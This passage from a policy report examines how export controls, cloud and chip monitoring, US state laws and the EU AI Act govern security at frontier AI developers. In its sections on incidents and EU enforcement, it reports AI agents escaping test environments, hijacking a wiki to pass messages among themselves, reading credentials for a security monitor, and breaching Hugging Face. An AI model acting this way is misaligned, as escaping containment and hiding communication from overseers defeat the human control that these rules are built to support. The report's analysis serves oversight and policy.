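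This was a clever way round the incentive problem, because a company that would not spend enough on security to protect outsiders might do so to get chips. The rule also treated weights as dangerous in themselves. It set a presumption of denial for exporting them to most destinations, on the grounds that one diverted copy could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model and that further copies would be hard to stop. Customers abroad could still use a model over the internet.

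Export controls mainly cover things that leave the United States or are transferred abroad, so the rule gave a developer training a model in Texas no new duty to secure its cluster. Export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, but the rule made an exception for model weights when the employee worked for a company from the United States or one of the listed allies.

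Nobody found out whether the security conditions worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The announcement followed protests from industry and allied governments, and came in the same month as the 15 May compliance deadline. Some older controls continued. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips destined for companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were shipped.

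### Knowing who rents the chips

A company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. Cloud providers already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections, because they need this for billing. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as possible today, and identity checks on customers as possible in the near term. But each provider sees only its own customers, so someone refused by one can go to another or split the work among several.

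Providers could also use software to recognise training runs. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. Even that accuracy may be too low. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 large jobs are training runs that a customer should have reported, and that the software misclassifies 5% of those runs and 5% of the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so more than 80% of its alarms would be false.

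The US government first added such checks to export licences. In January 2026 it began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the conditions included customer identification and safeguards on remote access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) went further when it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips may also need a licence if it later takes on such customers. Centres that were serving them before the rule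 have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media.

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. The rule formally repealed the diffusion rule as well.

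According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, "a large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. That is less than 1% of the cluster threshold in the 2023 order.

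At 40% utilization, 750 chips take about 39 days to perform 10^24 operations, just over a year to perform 10^25 and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold is therefore well below what a company needs to train a frontier model from scratch. A threshold this low makes more sense for a rule that also aims to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models, which takes fewer chips.

The rule partly accounts for customers who split their orders. It counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole, even if only digital links connect them. It is less clear whether the rule would cover a customer who rents 700 chips from each of four unrelated providers and connects them with a method like DiLoCo. Those 2,800 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 103 days, before allowing for losses from the slow connections.

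According to the law firm Wiley's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the export bureau advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that position. It regulates what happens to an exported chip, but does not call the rental itself an export. Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, called some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

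A law passed by Congress would be harder to challenge and harder for the next president to withdraw. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by a data-centre contractor, reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with rented chips. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman describes as offering money and anonymity to people who report violations of chip export rules. Both bills are about who gets computing power and, as these sources describe them, don't tell a frontier developer how to protect its own models.

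### Checks built into the chips

Inspectors could get information directly from a chip, which would reduce the need to trust its owner. To check a chip's location, trusted servers send it a coded request and time the reply. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Inspectors could then check whether registered chips were still where their owner said they were.

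Under a stricter scheme, called offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a permit that the authorities periodically renew. Another design lets a chip communicate at high speed only with an approved group of chips, which would make it hard to combine many small purchases into a secret cluster.

The most ambitious proposals would make the chip count its own operations. H100s already contain counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software can access them. One alternative puts thousands of small security circuits on each chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would take up about half a percent of an H100. Another places a separate processor in a tamper-proof case between the chip and the outside world. A single processor is easier to protect physically, but the scheme fails if someone defeats it, and nobody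 knows how much it would slow the chip.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop these checks, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work started at the beginning of 2027, the checks would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Millions of existing chips would still lack them, and Rahman notes that newer distributed methods can mix old chips with new ones.

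Permits that can switch off a chip also create a security risk. A saboteur who stole the keys, or worked for the licensing authority, might be able to stop a developer's whole cluster. The authority would therefore need at least as much protection against insiders as the companies it regulates.

### Licences, inspections and the nuclear comparison

Licensing gives the government the most power over a domestic cluster, because the government can refuse or withdraw permission. An export licence covers one transaction or one set of uses, whereas a licence to operate would continue for the life of the cluster, so a regulator could add conditions after an incident. The regulator would need staff who could judge whether a company had met those conditions, and any delay would be expensive for the owner of a large cluster.

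Proposals for international control often borrow from nuclear weapons treaties. Ansari describes Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Rahman recommends short-notice inspections and cites those the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022, which Rahman puts at 18 a year.

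The comparison works fairly well for detection and supply. Both technologies need equipment that few suppliers can make and large facilities that are hard to hide. Ansari also draws a useful lesson about standards of proof from nuclear inspections, where seals need only show when someone has broken them. Chip-level checks could aim for the same thing.

Treating a cluster as a controlled asset works less well for protecting the model weights that people might steal. Nuclear inspectors compare the material in a facility with the amount that should be there, so a theft shows up as a shortage. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal it. The diffusion rule warned that thieves could send copies anywhere in the world instantly. A training cluster is comparable to the equipment that enriches uranium, in that controlling it makes production harder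 but does not recover material that has already left.

AI hardware also has far more innocent uses than uranium. The same chips can recommend films, model the climate or train a dangerous system, and an inspector may have to examine a company's software and data to find out which. Security rules are meant to protect those secrets, and each inspector becomes another person with access to them. Rahman's estimate also implies that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds every year, which is not true of the uranium needed for a bomb.

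Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most, such as counting operations on the chip and proving mathematically how a company trained a model, are the least developed. Inspectors could check today that a declared building exists and holds roughly the declared number of chips, but proving that nobody used those chips for a banned training run is much harder.

### What cluster controls do about insiders

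A register shows where the machines are but does not stop an employee with valid access from copying a model or altering its training. If Google had registered every chip it owned, Linwei Ding's uploads would still have gone unnoticed for just as long. Customer checks wouldn't have stopped him either, since he worked for the owner. Export controls might have helped after the theft, by making it harder for his Chinese start-up to obtain the hardware it needed to use what he took.

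Most of the known failures, such as the intrusion into OpenAI's messages and the recorder in its conference room, also happened outside training clusters. The ByteDance case, in which an intern interfered with training itself, is an exception. A security duty that applied only inside the cluster might have helped ByteDance, but it would have done little about the other failures.

Cluster controls could still help a government decide which companies need stricter rules. It can't easily tell from outside which firms have dangerous models, but it can identify the firms with enough chips to train them. It could then require those firms to adopt access controls and vet their staff. For the most sensitive sites, it could base the detailed requirements on a draft such as the SL5 standard.

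Those duties would need to apply wherever the weights are kept. A developer trains a model in one cluster and then copies it to other data centres, some of which may belong to other companies, so that customers can use it. If the duties applied only to the training cluster, a thief would target another site. The duties would also have to cover offices and code repositories, where most of the algorithmic insights are.

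The 2023 order asked developers to disclose their security practices but did not set a minimum standard. The diffusion rule set conditions, including for staff, but mainly for data centres abroad. The rule of November 2026 focuses on who uses the chips and where they go. According to Morrison Foerster, it also removed the export category for model weights. American chip policy has therefore moved away from security inside the companies while tightening controls on access to computing power.

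A register could also create a new risk if it leaked, and the officials who kept it would be insiders with the access to leak it. A list of every large cluster's location, capacity and owner would help a foreign intelligence service choose a target, especially if it included each site's security plans. Unlike those plans, some of the locations are already public, because large data centres are hard to hide.

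## What do current laws and agreements require of AI companies' security?

No American law sets a minimum standard for how frontier developers protect their model weights. California requires large developers to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union imposes a general duty to keep powerful models secure and can impose fines proportional to turnover on companies that breach it. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements.

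### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". But the law doesn't mention staff vetting, logs or two-person approval, and it sets no minimum level of protection,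 so a company with a weak plan complies if it describes the plan honestly and carries it out.

The law makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic narrowed its standard on insiders today, as it did in May 2025, it would have to justify the change publicly but would not need anyone's permission. A company may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity, so the public may learn little from the framework's security provisions.

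Nobody inspects these companies, but large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another schedule they choose. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under this chapter.

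Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this requirement would not make a company report that a spy agency had copied its best model until someone was hurt as a result.

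The incidents of 2026 mostly fall outside the definition too. The Hugging Face breach was a cyberattack by models without meaningful human oversight, a danger the law lists, but the known damage was far below $1 billion. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's internal breach of 19 July, in which agents could read credentials for its security monitoring tool, comes closest to meeting that description, but lawyers could dispute whether the agents deceived anyone and whether a hacking test was designed to provoke what they did.

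The whistleblower rules may do more for security than the reporting rules, since the state has no inspectors. A frontier developer may not retaliate against employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. A large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on its investigation. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The whistleblower chapter defines incidents a little more broadly, so that a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage, which doesn't include a fall in the company's share value.

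### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of California's law, including the size thresholds, the clause on unreleased weights and the narrow definition of an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

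New York's act sets a stricter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The act has no whistleblower chapter.

The larger difference is that New York is creating a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services and charging large developers for its running costs. These developers must file a disclosure statement with the office at least every two years. If a developer is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns, or in the past five years has owned, 5% or more of the company. This is useful for security because RAND's SL4 measures include vetting investors, and a regulator needs to know who the investors are before it can ask about them.

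The office can also write rules, and the act suggests some, such as requiring more information after an incident. But its powers are mainly for obtaining information, so it could learn that a company's security was poor without clear authority to order improvements.

### Could Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. The order doesn't repeal either state's law. That would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling.

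Officials in both states can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, if the federal government adopts one that is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. Neither state has a similar arrangement for the security plan, so a federal law that displaced the state laws without replacing the security plan requirement would remove the only American rule requiring developers to keep their promises about protecting model weights.

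### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the two American states' laws. The Act presumes that models above this threshold pose "systemic risk", and its duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 55 requires the company to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

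The last of these is a real security requirement, which neither American state has. The duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market. In November 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but not these duties.

"Adequate" is vague, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a more detailed guide. Their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer can do to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act in some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined.

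Under the Code, a company first states which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these have to include insiders. It then adopts protections to match. For weights that it hasn't published, these include:

- keeping track of every place where the weights are stored, and encrypting them there and in transit
- limiting which people and programs can reach the weights, with a security review of any software that does
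- background checks on employees and contractors who have access to the weights or could reasonably obtain it
- training staff to recognise and report insider threats
- isolating models so that they are less able to copy themselves out
- checking training data for signs of tampering.

Under the last two items, the Code treats the model itself as a possible insider and covers sabotage as well as theft. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that the protection must last for the model's entire lifecycle. Models less capable than one the public can already download are exempt.

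The Code leaves out numbers like RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights. It also lets each company define the threats it must protect against, which could become a weakness. The Commission could now ask Anthropic, for example, whether a security standard that excludes "sophisticated insiders" is adequate for a frontier model.

The Act and the Code both focus on protecting the model. A company's ordinary network security gives algorithmic insights some protection, but the Code has nothing like the compartments that RAND researchers recommended for them.

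The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay", counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The theft of weights counts as a serious breach even if it injures nobody, so a company would have to report such a theft to the EU but not to California. The reports go to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

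### The Commission's first cases

For a year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that a further regulation took effect on 10 August. The regulation covers the technical access that companies must provide, the choice of independent experts, and a company's right to respond before it is fined.

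In the earlier model of security spending, a company with $1 billion at stake would be about $94 million worse off if it raised its spending from $43 million to the $180 million that is best for society. If the company's turnover is $20 billion, the largest EU fine for inadequate security is $600 million. The higher spending then pays for itself if the company expects at least a 16% chance of that fine. California's $1 million penalty, even if it were certain, would be enough only if the state could prove 94 separate violations.

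A 16% chance of detection may be hard to achieve. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said the powers were sufficient but the office needed more resources, technical expertise and political support.

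Enforcement began with requests for information. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Office had asked providers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

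The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that these could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. The requests also asked whether the agents had hit any organisation based in the EU.

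Companies have been inconsistent in reporting incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository. OpenAI did file a report about a dormant German-language wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts there over two months, using the site to pass messages to one another. The Commission would not say when it received the wiki report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it on time.

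The wiki case also exposed a gap in the categories. Agents that leave messages for each other on an abandoned website may be evading control without causing a serious breach or measurable harm. OpenAI complained that no clear standard covers this, which was a fair point according to The Next Web. Even so, the European system produced a report. According to Fortune (2026), no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

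### Does the research exemption cover the escapes?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company puts it on the market. This makes it unclear whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Some lawyers think it does not.

Their case depends on what kind of law the Act is. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that it is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market or into service. OpenAI did neither with the main model in the Hugging Face breach, which it never intended to release. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

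The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against applying its testing exemption. The exemption excludes tests in real-world conditions, and an agent on Hugging Face's production servers was in the real world. But the Act defines such tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which suggests the definition covers only trials that a company intends to run there, and OpenAI intended to keep its agents in a closed environment.

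The Commission's reading fits the security duty better. If the exemption covered everything before release, the Act would not require a company to secure a model's weights until the model went on sale, so the company could leave its internal models unguarded. A court might still hold that the legislators wrote the exemption that broadly.

The Commission could also take a narrower route and treat the escapes as evidence about how well both companies protect the other models they sell in the EU, which the Act plainly covers. The companies presumably use some of the same staff, networks and monitoring for those models as for their research. This approach wouldn't settle whether the tests themselves broke the law, but it would let the AI Office ask most of the same questions.

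Winning the argument might not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company ordered to restrict a model can reply that it has fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He would prefer that regulators check whether companies keep the commitments in the Code and specify what companies must do after an incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the problem is solved.

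### Testing a model is different from inspecting a company

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main contact with frontier developers. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary and concern what the models can do and how people might misuse them.

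In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This work improved the product's security, but the testers didn't need to know how many OpenAI employees could copy the model's weights, or whether anyone would notice if one did.

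Evaluators can test a model with a connection to it and enough time to try things, but inspecting how a company guards it requires access logs, staff interviews, site visits and permission to attempt a theft with an employee's credentials. A model can pass every test of its behaviour while its weights are stored on a badly protected server. Test results can still bear on security, because a government that knows a model is exceptionally good at hacking has a reason to ask for stronger protection.

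President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence, decides which models are strong enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

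The order states a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but places no duty on the companies that hold it. Its "insider-risk" requirements appear among the conditions for giving the government access, so they concern the safety of a model while officials have access to it. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

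The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order's firmest instructions concern AI as a means of attack. Agencies must strengthen their own networks, and the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Prosecutors would probably find it difficult to apply this instruction to a developer whose agents escaped by accident, because the main federal hacking statute generally requires intentional access.

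### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

A voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 deals more directly with how companies run themselves, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These are the right subjects for limiting insiders, but audits vary in rigor. Before the recorder was found at OpenAI, an auditor who only read the rules on who could enter the conference room would have been satisfied, while one who checked footage from nearby cameras might have noticed the engineer's alleged visits.

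The accord's value for security will depend on who chooses the auditors, whether they examine access to weights and clusters, and who sees their findings. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty of its own. A company that publicly said it was following the accord and then ignored it might face a claim that it had misled customers or investors. That is a weaker form of the accountability that California's law applies to published frameworks.

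President Trump signed another executive order the same day. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", which does nothing to protect model weights. The Justice Department uses the new term in the name of its Super Intelligence Force. Whatever the force's exact remit, the department enforces existing laws. It can prosecute an employee who steals a trade secret, but it cannot require the employer to prevent the theft unless Congress or a regulator has created that duty.

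### Which rules would have applied?

The recorder in OpenAI's conference room and the misuse of a contractor's access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview are useful tests of these rules because both began with access the company had given someone. Neither involved a known theft of model weights.

In the recorder case, criminal law worked as intended, and prosecutors charged the engineer, but almost no security requirements applied to the company. State law requires a plan for protecting weights, and the EU requires protection for models and the infrastructure that holds them. Neither covers ideas recorded by a microphone in a meeting room. The Code's background checks would have covered the engineer only if he had access to weights or could reasonably have obtained it.

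The contractor case fits European law better, because the Code covers unauthorised access to a model as well as theft. But the users gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, four months before the Commission could impose a fine, and the AI Act would apply only if Anthropic had put the model on the EU market. California's clause on security plans covers modifying or transferring weights, and people who merely use a hosted model do neither. The table treats RAISE as if it were already in force at the time.

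| Instrument | Does it bind the company? | Do outsiders check its security? | Hidden recorder | Contractor's misused access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, mainly to its own published plan | No routine inspection; the attorney general can sue | No specific duty | Only if the company's own plan covered it; no report without injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, in much the same way | A state office reviews filings and incident reports | No specific duty | Same as California |
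| EU AI Act | Yes, if it offers a large enough model in the EU | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models | Probably not, unless it exposed a model | Probably, if the model was on the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the Act | The AI Office can check whether signatories follow it | Background checks, if the engineer could reach weights | Yes, limits on access; a report if the breach was serious |
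| CAISI agreements | No legal duty to take part | No, they test models | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No, it measures models' hacking abilities | No | No, except for access arranged through the government |
| Accord of 29 September 2026 | No | Depends on the audits | Only if audits cover offices | Only if audits cover contractors |
| Federal criminal law | It mainly punishes the intruder | Only in a criminal investigation | Yes, against the person who hid it | Possibly, against the users |

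## Have security requirements reduced breaches in other industries?

The United States has imposed security requirements on chemical plants, power companies, hospitals and many other businesses. There is a fair amount of evidence on whether companies comply, much less on whether compliance makes them harder to steal from, and very little on whether the requirements reduce theft and sabotage.

Organizations can comply with a security requirement, and the required protection can work, without breaches becoming less common. Suppose a rule requires hospitals to encrypt patients' records. An inspector can check whether a hospital has done so, and a tester can check whether an intruder could still read the records. Neither check shows that thieves stole fewer records, because they may have found another way in. Showing that would require counting thefts, including the ones nobody noticed.

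### Eight American regimes

Mitch and colleagues compared compliance regimes in eight fields (they write "seven" but list eight). They picked regimes that differed in who ran them, what they protected and whether companies had to take part. They studied each regime's purpose, its origins and how it gets companies to comply.

| Field | Who runs the regime | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Department of Homeland Security, until 2023 | High-risk sites had to meet 18 performance standards |
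| Electricity | An industry body and a federal regulator | Ten standards for protecting the grid |
| Nuclear power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safeguards as a condition of the operating licence |
| Classified contracting | A Defense Department agency | Detailed procedures for handling secrets |
| Defence suppliers | Defense Department | Cybersecurity standards written into contracts |
| Cloud services | Federal government | Assessment and approval before agencies may use a service |
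| Health records | Department of Health and Human Services | Fixed rules combined with each organisation's own risk assessment |
| Payment cards | An industry council | 12 security requirements |

The regimes exist for different reasons. In electricity and payment cards, one careless company could endanger the others. Chemical plants and reactors can hurt people who have no dealings with the owner, and more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a chemical facility. This reason is the closest to the argument about frontier developers. With contractors and cloud companies, the government is protecting its own data and can refuse to do business with a company that won't comply.

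From these cases, Mitch and colleagues concluded that a working regime needs four things: a body with legal authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to check whether companies meet them; and penalties or the loss of benefits for companies that don't. Regimes that were weak on any of these tended to have lower compliance and more gaps in security. The researchers used the same four elements to sketch possible regimes for AI companies.

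The list is plausible, but it mostly describes what makes companies comply. Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which approach protects best, because so little public data exists on the security of the regulated companies. They also warn that some features of these regimes are political compromises, which a country might inherit by copying a whole regime.

### Do companies obey the rules?

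Companies that are allowed to vouch for their own compliance with security requirements often don't comply. The Defense Department at first let its suppliers declare that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of suppliers and found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls. The faults included missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), poor handling of software flaws and weak protection of sensitive information.

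The department decided that many suppliers would need an outside assessment to win contracts, but the change has been slow. According to TechInformed's *AI cyber guidance moves into regulated workflows*, the first phase of the new programme, from November 2025 to November 2026, still focused on self-assessment. A regulator that starts with self-assessment may therefore take many years to move to outside assessment.

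Health regulators had a similar experience. In the early years of HIPAA, the main American law on patients' data, they relied on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves. When officials began auditing a sample of organisations without waiting for complaints, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30% while breaches and complaints rose. At one point there were 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or roughly one for every 17,000. In 2024, the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to judge whether electronic records were safe.

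Outside checks can fail too. Payment-card companies rely partly on automated scanners that probe a business's systems for known flaws. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Rahaman, Wang and Yao, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, which found that some scanners regularly missed such flaws. Businesses could therefore be certified as compliant while still having serious weaknesses that a criminal could exploit.

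The electricity industry is the best example of a voluntary regime that became compulsory. For years an industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, published standards that some power companies did not fully follow. It asked Congress for help, and a 2005 act, passed two years after the grid's largest blackout, let it penalise companies that broke the rules. Some people want the same change for AI, so a comparison of security before and after the standards became compulsory would be especially valuable, but Mitch and colleagues don't give one. They do report that a 2019 federal review found the industry's cybersecurity standards still left out some of the practices that a leading standards organisation recommended.

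The chemical rules show that a security regime can weaken over time. A federal review in 2020 found that officials had not updated their cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant. The law behind the rules expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. In principle, researchers could compare security at the same plants with and without the rules. But if attacks on chemical plants are rare, several years without one would prove little about the rules' effect.

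A slow regulator can push people towards less secure options. The federal programme for approving cloud services could not keep up with applications, and some agencies used unapproved services while they waited.

Regulators also have to decide how detailed the rules should be. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the exact rules for classified work were easier to follow because they left no room for doubt. Another expert warned that companies treat such rules as a checklist and assume they are secure once they have completed it. Flexible rules, like the 18 chemical standards, let each site find its own solution but require a capable inspector to judge whether it is good enough.

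This record probably makes security requirements look worse than they are. Auditors look for faults, and a supplier that fails an audit may still be much better protected than it was before the rules existed, though nobody can tell without measurements from that time. The cases do show that a company's own claim to comply is poor evidence that it does, even when the requirement is legally binding.

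### Breach-notification laws and identity theft

The best-studied rules in this field require an organisation that loses people's personal data to notify those people, but don't require any particular protection. California's law took effect in 2003 and every US state had one by 2018, so researchers can compare states that had adopted a law with states that had not yet. Legislators expected companies to improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a notice.

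*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared changes in identity theft across all 50 states over half-year periods, using complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. It adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. The published version estimates that disclosure laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%.

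Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported that an early version of that estimate, using data up to 2007, put the reduction at only 2%. This was not statistically significant, so a trade newspaper announced that the laws didn't work. The blog post *Please read more carefully* correctly objected that failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. A later draft with two more years of data put the reduction at 5.7%, with a margin of error from 1.7% to 9.8%. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones.

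The percentage is also hard to interpret. The researchers present it as the fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but in the draft they measured all reported identity theft, including theft from stolen wallets and post. Corporate breaches cause at most about 35% of the cases whose origin is known. If that share holds for all cases, and the laws affected only the cases caused by breaches, a 5.7% fall in the total implies a fall of at least 16% in those cases. That seems a large effect for laws that mainly require companies to send letters, so something else may have contributed.

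Identity theft can fall without companies becoming more secure, because people who receive a breach notice can cancel a card or freeze their credit, which stops a thief from using data the company has already lost. Romanosky and colleagues could not separate this effect from better security. The difference matters for AI because the public has no similar way to stop a thief from using a stolen model.

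*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) examines each provision of these laws separately, using complaints since 2000. It compares each state that adopts a provision with a weighted average of other states that had similar trends before the adoption.

| Provision | Change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must also tell a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Duty to notify covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
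| Basic duty to notify, or a right for victims to sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Company must disclose even breaches it considers low-risk | About 5% more |

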